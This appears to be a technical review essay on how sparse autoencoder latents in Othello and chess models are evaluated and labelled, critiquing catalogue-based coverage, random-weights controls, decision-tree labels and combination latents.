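Suppose a model represents 1,000 features, and the catalogue covers only the 128 disc properties of Othello. The total is invented because nobody knows the real one. An SAE that finds half the catalogue has found 64 features. Its true recall is 0.15 if it also finds 10% of the other 872 features (about 87), and 0.85 if it finds 90% of them (about 785). If we know nothing about those 872, true recall could be anything from 0.06 to 0.94.

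Measured recall can be too high or too low, whereas measured precision can only be too low if the matches are correct. Measured recall can also rank SAEs in the wrong order. An SAE that finds 60% of the catalogued features and 20% of the rest has a true recall of 0.25, while one that finds 40% of the catalogued features and 50% of the rest has a true recall of 0.49. The formula also applies to coverage if average best F1 scores replace the shares of features found.

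Recall measured on the catalogue would be a fair estimate of recall on all the model's features if the catalogue were a random sample of them. Jain and colleagues can estimate a classifier's recall from the labelled positives, without knowing α, because they assume that those positives are a random sample of all positives. If 128 features were drawn at random from 1,000, a measured recall of 0.5 would put true recall between about 0.42 and 0.58, with 95% confidence.

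A random catalogue would also be very unlikely to reverse the order of A and B. Suppose each real latent detects a different feature. A has 800 real latents and B has 400, so a random 12.8% of the features would match about 102 latents of A and 51 of B. Both measured precisions would be far too low, but they would be in the right order.

No board-game catalogue is such a sample, and it's hard to see how anyone could draw one without already having the complete list. Karvonen and colleagues chose their strategic chess properties using knowledge of the game and earlier work on AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind. They warn that their metrics are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions". Each property also needs a short program that computes it, which favours concepts people already have words for. The 128 Othello entries apply one idea to 64 squares, so an SAE that does well on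 one square will probably do well on many others. This makes the entries weaker evidence about unlisted features than 128 unrelated properties would be.

The choice of disc properties could bias recall in either direction. Halfway through a 60-move game, 34 squares hold discs, so 34 of the 128 properties are true at once. Training penalises active latents, so an SAE may learn latents for rarer properties but not one for each square. Recall could then be higher on features outside the catalogue than on those in it. But the model relies heavily on the board to predict moves, so the board may take up a large part of the activations. An SAE trained to reconstruct them might then recover the board better than minor features.

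The catalogue may also include properties that the model does not represent, which lowers coverage even for a good SAE. For chess, linear probes reach an F1 of only 0.68 on whether the player to move has a fork and 0.67 on whether there is a pin. The best SAE latents reach 0.38 and 0.33. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent such properties linearly. An SAE latent could then miss them for the same reason a linear probe does, since both are computed from a weighted sum of the activations. In the blog post, Karvonen says that nobody knows the highest coverage an SAE could reach and that a faithful SAE might score well below 1.0.

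### False matches push scores up

So far the calculations have assumed that a latent which matches a property really detects it. The random-weights control shows that this is not always true. A chess model with random weights has learned nothing about the game, yet its SAEs do nearly as well as those of the trained model on some properties:

| Property | Coverage, trained model | Coverage, random weights |
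|---|---|---|
| Player to move has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player to move has both bishops | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player to move may still castle | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is available | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The random model's coverage is 0.11 for the placement of pieces. Karvonen and colleagues explain its high scores on other properties by correlations with the move number or with patterns in the text. Most players still have a queen early in the game, so a latent that tracks how far the game has gone can score well as a queen detector. Castling has its own notation in the transcript, so a latent can respond to those characters without any information about the board.

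F1 also depends on how often a property holds. A latent that is active in every position has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share *p* of positions where the property holds, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Such a latent would score 0.93 on "the player to move has a queen" if that held in 87% of positions, and 0.52 on "can give check" if that held in 35%.

Karvonen and colleagues do not report how often these properties hold, so this explanation is a guess, but another of their results fits it. On the random model, linear probes trained to detect an available check had an F1 of 0.19, compared with 0.52 for the best SAE latent. A probe trained for accuracy would mostly predict "no" for a property that usually doesn't hold, which would give it a low F1. A latent that is always on avoids that penalty, even though it detects nothing.

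The coverage of 0.96 on "has a queen" is therefore very weak evidence of what the chess SAE has recovered, even though it looks like one of the SAE's best results. The coverage on "is in check" is much better evidence. An average over both kinds of property depends on how many easy ones the researcher happened to include.

If *w* of the *m* matched latents are false matches, true precision is (*m* − *w* + *u*)/*D*. The measured value *m*/*D* is then no longer a lower limit, and it is too high whenever false matches outnumber real uncatalogued features.

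Karvonen and colleagues removed a large source of false matches from the board-state scores by not scoring chess pieces on their starting squares, where a piece's presence is easy to guess from how far the transcript has gone. With those squares excluded, an SAE on the first layer of the trained model had a board reconstruction score of 0.01, which makes sense because linear probes find very little board information in that layer. With them included, the same SAE scored 0.52, while the linear probe's F1 rose only from 0.98 to 0.99.

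The random-weights control looks less reassuring in language models. *SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs on a trained and a randomly initialised version of the language model Pythia-1B. Most scores that use labelled concepts were clearly higher for the trained model. But the random model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a concept's latents affects only that concept. *SAEBench* cautions that its metrics were meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

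Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested a score that needs no catalogue. A language model writes a description of each latent, and the score measures how well the description predicts where the latent fires. In many settings, SAEs on random and trained Pythia models got similar scores. The random models' latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe.

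Heap and colleagues also suggest why board games separate trained models from random ones more clearly than language does. Any given word or concept is usually rare in language, and a random network may preserve this sparsity well enough for an SAE to find it. Useful concepts in a board game need not be rare, and they often depend on many earlier moves. For example, a random network can pass on the character for a knight, but it has not learned to compute which square the knight is on.

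## How have researchers tried to label them?

The simplest way to label a latent is to look for what the positions that activate it most have in common. This doesn't require a list of known features, so it can reveal properties that nobody thought to list. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, tried it on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Poupart looked at the 16 samples that most activated each of a few hand-picked latents. One latent seemed to concern the protection of pieces, and another threats by a rook. Poupart also found latents that would mean little to a chess player, such as one that fires mostly on the corner square a1.

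A label based on the strongest activations can be too narrow. For example, when the chess latent that Karvonen describes is above half its maximum activation, there is almost always a black bishop on g4, but the bishop is missing in about a fifth of all cases where the latent fires.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, therefore checked their guesses. They studied a later, transformer version of Leela, in which each latent can fire on any of the 64 squares. They trained transcoders for the MLP sublayers and similar sparse units for the attention sublayers, looked at the squares that activated a unit most, wrote a rule by hand, and measured how well the rule matched the unit's firings. These are some of their results:

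| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Square the model is most likely to move to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square the model is most likely to move from | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Square of the same colour as the one under the player's own king | 100% | 8.6% |
| Target of a mate-in-one threat by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Two of these labels describe the model's own choice of move, which a catalogue of pieces on squares would miss. But the low recall is a problem. Half the squares on a chessboard have the same colour as the king's square, but the unit with that label fires on fewer than one in ten of them, and the label's F1 is only 0.16. The label must leave out something else that determines when the unit fires.

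Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to rules that are too coarse and to feature splitting, in which several narrow latents each cover part of one general feature. They take the high precision as evidence that their labels are valid, which seems too generous because a broad enough rule is true almost whenever a unit fires. Their list has 21 units out of nearly half a million, and they describe it as non-exhaustive, so it doesn't show how many units are hard to label.

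Three chess players also rated how consistent each unit's activations looked, from 1 to 5. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15, the attention units 3.73 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05. A high rating means a player saw a pattern, but nobody had to write the pattern down and test it.

Inspection requires a person to look at every latent. To reduce this work, Poupart grouped latents by when they fire, using hierarchical clustering, which merges similar items into ever larger groups. This produces a tree of latents but doesn't label any of them, and many latents fell outside the main clusters.

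A language model can also inspect the latents and label them. Poupart was wary of this because it adds another black box, and the approach seems to be rare for game-playing models. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt with language models that play the board game Diplomacy. Three experts judged 20 descriptions from automatic labelling of SAE features and 20 from an extended method called Meta-Autointerp. They found 85% of the first set interpretable and 75% helpful, compared with 90% and 95% of the second. "Interpretable" meant that an expert could easily and unambiguously apply the description to new examples. A description can pass that test and still be wrong about when the latent fires, so the researchers tested predictive usefulness separately.

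### Testing every property in the catalogue

When researchers have a catalogue of known features, a program can compare latents with it without human inspection, as Karvonen and colleagues do to compute coverage. For a chess SAE, comparing 8,192 latents with 768 piece properties at ten activation cut-offs produces about 63 million scores.

The resulting labels can only come from the catalogue. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, show what this can miss. Their transformer plays the Game of Hidden Rules, sorting nine objects into four buckets and being told only whether each move is accepted. One of two hidden rules decides which shape belongs in which bucket. The catalogue has eight entries, one for each of the four shapes and four buckets.

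Tan and colleagues also looked at the 64 decisions that most strongly activated individual latents. One latent fired when the agent began an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1. That move is correct under only one of the two rules, and it succeeded about half the time. The catalogue labels "circle" and "bucket 1" could each fit this latent, but neither would show that the agent is testing a guess about the rule.

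Latents that each fit a label well can also make a poor detector when researchers combine them. Tan and colleagues grouped all the latents with at least 80% precision for a bucket and counted a group as on if any member was on. The groups fired on every decision involving their bucket, but their average precision was only 51%. This can happen when latents fire correctly on the same decisions but incorrectly on different ones. Suppose four latents all fire on the same 80 decisions that involve the bucket, and each also fires on 20 that don't, with no overlap between those sets of 20. Each latent has a precision of 80%, but the group fires on 80 decisions that involve the bucket and 80 that don't, for a precision of 50%.

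The program that computes a property can be wrong too. Du and colleagues tested each latent against disc stability on 104,000 boards. Their program counts a disc on the edge as stable if it is next to a stable disc, and they mention no condition on colour. But if a black disc is next to a white corner and the square on its other side along the edge is empty, White can play there and flip it. A latent that tracked true stability would score lower for disagreeing with these labels. Du and colleagues suggest that their "stability" latents may instead respond to a mixture of simpler edge and corner patterns.

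### Fitting a decision tree

Zhang's decision trees can also label combinations of properties. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the games through the model and record where each latent fires.
2. Sample equal numbers of positions where the latent is on and where it is off.
3. Replay the games to those positions and compute about 700 yes-or-no descriptors, the entries of the catalogue.
4. Fit trees of increasing depth, up to ten tests in a row, to predict from the descriptors whether the latent is on.
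5. Keep the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99 on validation positions or, if there is none, the tree with the best F1.

Each path through the tree that ends in "on" is a list of conditions, and a short tree can serve as a label. For example, one latent in the layer 1 SAE fires until someone plays on either of two particular squares, and a tree with two tests predicts this with an F1 of 0.994. Most trees with an F1 above 0.99 need at most four tests in a row.

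Deeper trees are harder to use as labels, since a tree of depth ten can have 1,024 endpoints. In layer 4, 74% of the transcoder latents that Zhang counts as interpretable need a tree of depth five to ten.

The trees also ignore how strongly a latent fires. The endgame latent in the layer 1 transcoder rises from 0.9 at move 27 to 11.0 at move 32. A tree that predicts only "on" or "off" treats those two activations as the same, so we can't tell from its label whether the latent measures how close the game is to ending.

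### Turning trees into rules for neurons

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (October 2025), Aditya Singh and colleagues fitted decision trees to predict how strongly neurons activate. They labelled the model's MLP neurons, 2,048 in each layer, rather than SAE latents. The trees have a depth of at most four and use 320 descriptors, which give the contents of every square, the last move and the discs it flipped.

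Singh and colleagues scored each tree by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree explains. In layer 5, R² was above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The trees also did better than two simpler methods, a sparse linear regression and a program that learns short rules.

To turn a tree into a rule, the researchers first split its endpoints into high and low activations, using the threshold that leaves the least variation within the two groups. They then write each path to a high endpoint as a set of conditions joined by AND, and join the paths with OR. A rule might read "(C0 is empty AND D1 is an enemy disc AND E2 is an own disc) OR ...". The software also simplifies the conditions, so "not an enemy disc and not empty" becomes "own disc". A researcher can then enter a board pattern and get a list of the neurons whose rules it satisfies.

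Even an accurate rule may not explain what a neuron does. Singh and colleagues examined the four neurons that best detected a flip on G2. Their output weights suggest that two of them write "G2 is an enemy disc" into the residual stream. The other two have different functions related to the same square.

The figure of 45% doesn't apply to latents. A neuron is part of the model, so an SAE can't be the reason it has no label, whereas a latent may be an artefact of the SAE's training. But a neuron may respond to several unrelated features, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. An OR rule for such a neuron may list unrelated patterns rather than describe one concept.

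Zhang argues that this mixing of features limited the neuron trees to an R² of about 0.8, and that sparse latents remove the limit because many of them reach an F1 above 0.99. The comparison is weak, since Zhang used a smaller board, deeper trees and more than twice as many descriptors. F1 also ignores how strongly a latent is active, which R² takes into account. Suppose a latent is off in half the positions and takes each value from 1 to 11 equally often in the rest. A tree that correctly predicts whether the latent is on in every position has an F1 of 1.00, but if it predicts nothing more about the latent's value, its R² is at most 0.64.

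Researchers used logical labels for neurons before anyone applied them to Othello. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes a search that starts with single concepts and combines them with AND, OR and NOT, keeping the ten best formulas at each step. It scores a formula by intersection over union, which is the number of cases where the formula and the neuron are both on divided by the number where at least one is. An F1 of 0.90 corresponds to 0.82 on this scale. The search in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) also estimates each formula's score first, so it can skip those that can't rank among the best. Such searches could be useful for latents with long decision trees, because the usual way to fit a tree is to choose one test at a time, which can produce a long tree even when a short formula exists.

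### When a random forest fails too

Zhang's comparison of trees with random forests, the source of the Simple and Feature Insufficient shares, is meant to explain why some trees fail. The forests use the same descriptors, and their trees also have a depth of at most ten. With the pass mark at an F1 of 0.90, there are four classes in all:

| | Forest passes | Forest fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Tree passes** | Simple | DT Superior |
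| **Tree fails** | Complex but Explainable | Feature Insufficient |

If the forest passes but the single tree fails, the descriptors must contain enough information, and the tree was too simple to use it. The latent still has no label, because nobody can read 100 deep trees as one rule. If both fail, Zhang concludes that the catalogue lacks a suitable descriptor. This inference is weaker, because a forest can fail for at least three other reasons.

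One is the depth limit, which allows a tree only ten tests. Suppose a latent on the 6×6 board fires when the player to move can play in an empty corner. Three lines of five squares lead away from the corner, and the move is legal if, along any of them, one or more enemy discs are followed by one of the player's own. If all 15 squares hold enemy discs, the move is illegal, but replacing any disc on the four squares of a line farthest from the corner with the player's own would make it legal. A tree that tests single squares must therefore check all twelve of these squares to be sure. The catalogue contains every fact the tree needs, but no short way to express their combination. A forest may get closer by combining its trees' votes, though each tree has the same limit. Such boards are rare, so the effect on F1 could be small, but Zhang describes the later layers as checking for legal moves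 in several directions at once.

Some latents may also end up in the Feature Insufficient class because they have too few examples. Zhang fits trees to latents that are active in as few as three positions. If the validation set has five such positions, a tree that misses one and makes no other mistake has an F1 of 0.89 and fails. Zhang's examples also show that a forest can fail when a suitable descriptor exists. For one layer 4 transcoder latent with 71 positive examples, a simple tree reached 0.923 but the forest reached only 0.833. If the tree had also fallen just short, the latent would have been classed as Feature Insufficient.

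The third reason is that a latent turns on when a weighted sum of the model's activations passes a threshold. If that sum reflects small contributions from dozens of squares, a series of yes-or-no tests will approximate it badly, even if every square is in the catalogue. Zhang accepts that trees have this weakness and says the forest only partly compensates for it.

Zhang's example of a Feature Insufficient latent is N6674, in the layer 4 transcoder. The tree reaches an F1 of 0.818 and the forest 0.863, which Zhang calls a marginal improvement and takes as confirmation that the descriptors are inadequate. N6674 has 1,000 positive examples, so a shortage of data is an unlikely cause. But the forest closes more than half the gap between the tree's score and the pass mark of 0.90, and we can't tell from these scores whether better descriptors, deeper trees or a different kind of classifier would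 close the rest.

A more direct test would look for pairs of positions that match on all 700 descriptors, but where the latent is on in one and off in the other. If there are many such pairs, the catalogue lacks information that affects the latent, and no classifier using only those descriptors could make up for it. If there are none among a large number of matching pairs, the catalogue probably contains the information but lacks a short way to express it.

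### The sampling trap

Balanced sampling may also inflate Zhang's tree scores, by an amount that depends on how often a latent fires. Let *p* be the share of positions where a latent fires, *t* the share of those that the tree catches, and *f* the share of the other positions where the tree wrongly predicts a firing. Then:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pt}{pt + p + (1-p)f}$$

If *t* is 99% and *f* is 1%, the F1 is 0.99 on a balanced sample. It falls to 0.66 if the latent fires on 1% of all positions, because false alarms are then as common as correct predictions of firing.

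The table compares that tree with one that just reaches Zhang's threshold of 0.90 on balanced data:

| How often the latent fires | F1 if *t* = 99%, *f* = 1% | F1 if *t* = 90%, *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced sample) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| 3% | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The lower rows are realistic. Dividing the average number of active latents by the number of live ones gives an average firing rate of 3% to 5% in Zhang's SAEs, depending on the layer, and 1% to 7% in the transcoders. Many individual latents must fire less often than average.

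Zhang doesn't say how the validation positions were chosen, but the thesis describes only one sampling step, which produces balanced examples. If the validation positions came from that step, many latents that pass at 0.90 would fail on whole games.

A rule with no misses and no false alarms has an F1 of 1.00 at any firing rate, but a small sample can't establish that a rule is exact. If a tree makes no mistakes on 200 positions where the latent is off, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. For a latent that fires on 1% of positions, that rate would give an F1 of 0.57.

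This is easy to fix. Zhang already has the recordings needed to measure each latent's firing rate, and could put that rate into the formula along with *t* and *f* from the balanced sample. Scoring the trees on complete games would be even better, because it would include many more "off" positions. Singh and colleagues tested their on-off trees for neurons on a separate set of 500 games.

### Lucky fits among hundreds of descriptors

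Searching 700 descriptors also makes it easy to find one that fits by chance. Suppose a latent has three "on" positions and three "off" positions, and each descriptor's value at each position is an independent coin toss. A given descriptor then has a 2/2⁶, or 1 in 32, chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about 22 of the 700 would do it. With ten positions of each kind, the expected number falls to about 0.001. Real descriptors are not independent coin tosses, but rare latents are clearly the most likely to be matched by chance. A tree can also combine descriptors, so it has many more ways to fit by chance.

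Testing on validation positions should catch most lucky fits, but a latent with only three positive examples can't have many left for validation. Zhang also uses the validation score to choose the tree's depth and to report how well the tree fits. Choosing the best of up to ten depths makes the reported score somewhat too high, especially when the validation set is small.

This could change how to interpret the DT Superior class. For one of its latents, which has 30 positive examples, the tree has an F1 of 1.000 and the forest 0.929. Zhang says the forest overfitted, but the tree may have been lucky, since its depth was the one that scored best on those validation positions.

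Singh and colleagues took more precautions, limiting trees to four tests in a row and requiring at least 50 training positions at every endpoint. They also tried training sets of different sizes for their on-off trees, and using more than 6,000 games barely increased the number of neurons with a good fit.

One useful control would be to shuffle each latent's on-off labels among the positions and fit the trees again, since any tree that still passed would have done so by luck. Another would be to fit trees to the latents of an SAE trained on a random-weights model, which would show how often trees fit well when the model has learned nothing about the game. Zhang reports neither control, so it is unclear how many of the 3,441 SAE latents that pass at 0.90 do so by luck.

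## Are they combinations of known features?

Many of the trees that fit Zhang's latents test several properties in a row, so latents that match no single property may often be combinations of listed ones. Training can favor such combinations because one latent for two features can give a lower loss than two separate latents.

### What a combination saves

Suppose a model represents "own disc on C4" by adding a direction *a* to its activations and "enemy disc on C5" by adding a direction *b*. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. When both discs are there, an SAE with a separate latent for each needs an activation of 1 from both, for a total of 2. An SAE with a latent along the normalised sum needs only that one:

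$$a + b = \sqrt{2}\,\cdot\,\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The total activation is then √2, about 1.41, and the reconstruction is just as exact. This lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ whenever both discs are present, where λ is the penalty's weight. The SAE also has one active latent instead of two, which matters for designs such as TopK. The reduction grows with the number of features. Five discs give a total activation of 5 with separate latents but √5, about 2.24, with a single latent for all five.

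Each disc also occurs without the other, so adding a latent for the pair means the SAE needs three latents, one for C4 alone, one for C5 alone and one for both. The combination lowers the loss overall if 0.59λ, multiplied by the share of positions with both discs, is more than the extra latent would take off the loss if it represented something else. Combinations are therefore more likely when pairs are common and dictionaries are wide. If two features always occur together, no extra latent is needed and the combination always gives the lower loss. If their strengths vary independently, the combination helps less, because a single latent fixes the ratio between them. For strengths of 1 and 0.5, the best fit along the sum leaves an error of 0.35.

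Othello looks like a favourable case, since each disc is either present or absent and a position contains many discs. In an ideal model, each of the 128 disc properties would have its own direction, at right angles to all the others. We could then divide the board into blocks and give each block one latent for every arrangement of own discs, enemy discs and empty squares except the all-empty one. A ReLU encoder can compute all of these latents exactly.

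| Squares per block | Latents needed | Active on a full board | Total activation on a full board | Best F1 for one disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 64 | 64 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 256 | 32 | 45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 16 | 32 | 0.07 |

The last column assumes that all arrangements of the other squares in a block are equally common. An SAE with 4,096 latents has enough for three copies of the four-square version, which would have a lower loss than the single-square version. Training may never find such a tidy solution, but the arithmetic shows that using one latent per disc does not minimise the loss, even when the model has one direction per disc.

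Coverage would fall from 1.00 to 0.07 as the blocks grew, but board reconstruction would stay perfect because each latent is fully precise for every disc in its arrangement.

### The gap between the two scores

Real SAEs also score higher on reconstruction than on coverage, with 0.85 and 0.48 in chess. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap to latents for configurations such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3.

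A latent that fires only when both pieces are there has a precision of 1 for each. If it fires in 30% of the positions with a knight on f3, its F1 for the knight is 2 × 0.30/1.30, or 0.46. If four such latents fire independently of one another, at least one fires in 76% of those positions, for a combined F1 of 0.86. These F1 scores are close to the real ones for chess.

But the gap could also arise without any combinations, because the two scores weight properties differently. Coverage counts rare and common placements equally, while board reconstruction is averaged over positions, so common placements affect it most. Suppose an SAE had a perfect latent for each of the most common 48% of placements and none for the rest. If those placements made up 75% of the pieces in each position, its coverage would be 0.48 and its reconstruction score would be 0.86. This explanation is weaker in Othello,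 where most disc properties are common, but the gap may also be smaller there, since reconstruction is 0.95 and coverage may be 0.78 instead of the published 0.52.

For some properties, coverage is instead higher than reconstruction. Coverage of "the player to move can give check" is 0.54, but reconstruction is 0.27, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to a lack of latents precise enough for this property.

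Individual latents are better evidence than the gap. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* describes latents that divide checks by the attacking piece and its direction. The post lists separate latents for a rook or queen attacking from above the king, a rook or queen attacking from the side, a bishop or queen attacking from the top left, and a knight. If the catalogue has a single entry for check, each of these latents would have low recall and could go unmatched. The labels are approximate because almost all of these latents had some exceptions. Many other latents had no intuitive explanation. An SAE also doesn't have to divide check this way, since Karvonen and colleagues found a latent that detected check in general with an F1 of 1.00.

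He et al. found similar divisions in the first layer of an OthelloGPT. One latent is for a move at c-1 that flips the disc on its right, and another is for a move at c-1 that flips the disc at its top right. Neither would have full recall for "the current move is c-1".

Huben also found combinations among the latents behind the 9 out of 180 result. Some latents pointed in nearly the same direction as a linear probe but were poor detectors of any single square. One of them fired when all five squares from F2 to F6 held white discs, and more weakly when all five from E2 to E6 did. Huben could easily interpret this latent, but it matched nothing in a catalogue of single squares. Huben had not analysed the vast majority of the latents, and no one seems to have published a count of how many unmatched latents are combinations.

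### The argument over 9 out of 180

Huben's result started a discussion about whether SAEs should find single squares. Joseph Bloom, who develops software for training SAEs, objected that "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning the set of concepts a model uses to represent the world. He argued that disc colour isn't necessarily one of the model's own units just because a probe can read it from the activations. What an SAE should find depends on the algorithm inside OthelloGPT, which nobody had described well. Bloom made an exception for "this square is a legal move", which he expected latents to detect.

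Bloom also made the sparsity argument that even if the model represents A, the penalty on activity could lead an SAE to learn "A and B" and "A and not B" instead. He therefore predicted that groups of latents should classify squares well even where single latents do not. He suggested testing this with sparse probes, which are classifiers trained on the latents but allowed to use only a few of them.

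Huben replied that a model might contain a human-readable ontology as well as an alien one. An SAE could then find many interpretable latents and still miss the concepts people were looking for. He worried that this could also happen with a much more capable AI system. He agreed that the sparsity problem was plausible and that someone should test it.

Another reader, after talking to the SAE researcher Logan Riggs, suggested that SAEs might learn combinations because of the games in the training data. If long runs of same-coloured discs are common, an SAE can reduce its loss by representing a run directly instead of building it from individual squares. In that case, training on different games could change the latents a lot, while changing the training settings might make little difference.

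Karvonen and colleagues later tested a version of Bloom's prediction using board reconstruction, which measures how well a group of latents detects each disc. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen contrasts this method with Huben's search for single latents with both high precision and high recall. He says part of the motivation came from studies of chess experts, who remember realistic positions very well but not random ones, which suggests that they store meaningful patterns instead of separate pieces.

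The Othello score of 0.95 supports Bloom's prediction, but the test is looser than the one he proposed because any number of latents can contribute to one disc. The score is also consistent with Huben's point. The board is mostly recoverable from the latents, but a researcher needs to know in advance to look for squares. Someone who had only the latents and had never seen an Othello board might not work out that the model tracks 64 squares.

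The explanation based on runs of discs seems untested. A direct test would be to train a model and an SAE on games with fewer long runs and count the single-square latents again.

### Toy models where the parts are known

Planted features make it easier to check whether an SAE has replaced a model's own features with combinations of them. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders et al., 2024) used four planted features, *x*₁, *x*₂, *y*₁ and *y*₂. Every input contained one *x* and one *y*, so there were four possible pairs. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, with the *x* features at opposite ends of one axis and the *y* features at opposite ends of the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on the compressed data.

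When the *x* and the *y* in an input always had the same strength, the SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, which correspond to pairs. Only one of five runs found any planted feature. A reader pointed out that this was the right answer for that data. The points all lie on the diagonals, and a single pair latent can represent each one with an activation of √2 times the strength, while separate latents for *x* and *y* need a total of 2 times the strength. Evan Anders accepted the criticism and wrote that the true features of the data were not the ones he had claimed.

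The SAEs learned pairs even more cleanly when the two strengths varied independently. The points then fill a square whose sides run parallel to the planted directions, so the data do contain information about the planted features. A different reader's argument that the data held no trace of these features, and that the SAE therefore could not be expected to recover them, seems too strong here. However, the penalty is lower when the latents lie along the square's diagonals, which are the pair directions. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1 and the SAE reconstructs every point exactly, the average total activation is 1.00 with latents for the planted features and 0.94 with latents for the pairs.

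In the experiment most relevant to Othello, Anders and colleagues let features also appear alone, as discs do. When 75% of the inputs contained a single feature, more SAEs recovered the planted features, but many still did not, and no choice of learning rate or sparsity penalty reliably fixed this.

These remaining failures are more likely to come from training that gets stuck than from the sparsity penalty. With four latents, exact reconstruction and the same layout of features, the average total activation is about 0.63 for the planted features and 0.77 for the pairs. The penalty would favour the pairs only if features appeared alone less than about 22% of the time. Demian Till, whose earlier post had argued that the penalty could favour common combinations, noticed a similar problem in the equal-strength experiment, where the SAEs often failed to find the best solution to their own training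 objective. He suspected that the small number of dimensions was the cause. Riggs pointed to an older experiment with many more features and dimensions in which some settings recovered all the features, though Anders noted that its averages could hide problems with a few strongly correlated features.

This limits how far the toy result applies to SAEs on board games. Four latents cannot cover both the single features and the pairs, but a dictionary with thousands of latents can, so combinations could be useful there even if features often appear alone. Karvonen and colleagues found that doubling the width improved coverage, whereas a shift toward combinations might have made the detectors for single squares worse. At least some of the added capacity therefore went into better detectors for single properties.

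The number of active latents may matter more than the width. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses toy models with correlated planted features and finds that an SAE learns incorrect features if this number is wrong. Among other things, it measures how much the directions of different latents overlap. A latent for "A and B" and one for "A and C" overlap because they share A, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 if the three features are at right angles. In a toy model with 50 features, the average overlap was lowest when the number of active latents roughly matched the true number of active features. This still held with the 50 features in 40 dimensions, where the features themselves must overlap a little.

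Othello positions have many true properties at once, so a sparsity target that suits language could be too strict for them. An SAE with 20 active latents can't give a separate latent to each of the 34 discs on the board halfway through a game, so it must combine several discs in one latent or leave some out.

### Does the model make the combinations itself?

A combination latent may correspond to something the model computes, or the SAE may have combined features that the model keeps separate. Nanda and colleagues changed OthelloGPT's predicted moves by editing separate features for the contents of squares, so those features do exist. A latent for five white discs in a row therefore does not show that the model lacks features for the five squares.

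But combinations are also useful for predicting legal moves. A legal move requires at least three facts to be true at once, such as "F2 is empty, F3 is an enemy disc and F4 is an own disc", and the model has to check many such patterns.

In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager looked for these patterns in OthelloGPT's MLP neurons, which can be studied without training an SAE. By their count, 1,036 patterns on the board can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns with an F1 above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, neurons tied to a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns at that threshold. When they counted every neuron with an F1 above 0.90, the share rose to 90.6%.

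The team also switched these neurons off. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the move in question by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. In layer 7, switching them off raised its probability by 15%, so neurons there seem to make legal moves less probable, perhaps to keep the predictions evenly spread. The researchers' best guess was that the model uses a "bag of independent heuristics", although they could not rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

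Some heuristics are sometimes wrong about the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* quotes one from layer 1: if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as enemy discs. When the rule is wrong, later layers have to correct it. A latent that followed this rule would be a combination of simple facts about the last move and filled squares, but it would imperfectly match every disc colour it helps to predict.

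Singh and colleagues tested the legal-move patterns more specifically. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one of the patterns, then compared positions where only that pattern held with positions where only the other did. For the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with the targeted pattern, against 0.76% of the others. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons respond to particular combinations and not just to the legality of the square. But the probability didn't fall that far in more than 90% of the targeted positions, so the model must have other ways to reach the same prediction.

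The evidence is weaker for how the model updates the colours of discs. Jim Maar, in a bachelor's thesis project, expected to find neurons that each detect a particular line of discs to flip. He defined a rule by the disc at the end of the line, the direction and the number of discs to flip, and assigned neurons to rules by how much their average activation rose when the rule applied. He then replaced the activations of the other neurons with their averages. If the theory were right, the remaining neurons should still have flipped the correct discs, but they did no better than when he replaced every neuron, except in later layers, where he had left many neurons untouched.

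Maar calls this mild evidence against the bag of heuristics, which seems fair. He tested one set of rules, thinks his criterion for assigning neurons could have been stricter, and does not rule out a bug. His result is also about flips, while the best evidence for pattern neurons is about legal moves. Singh and colleagues find that neurons with clear rules are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, while earlier layers seem to build up the board in a more distributed way. So combination latents are more likely to reflect the model's own computation in later layers than in earlier ones.

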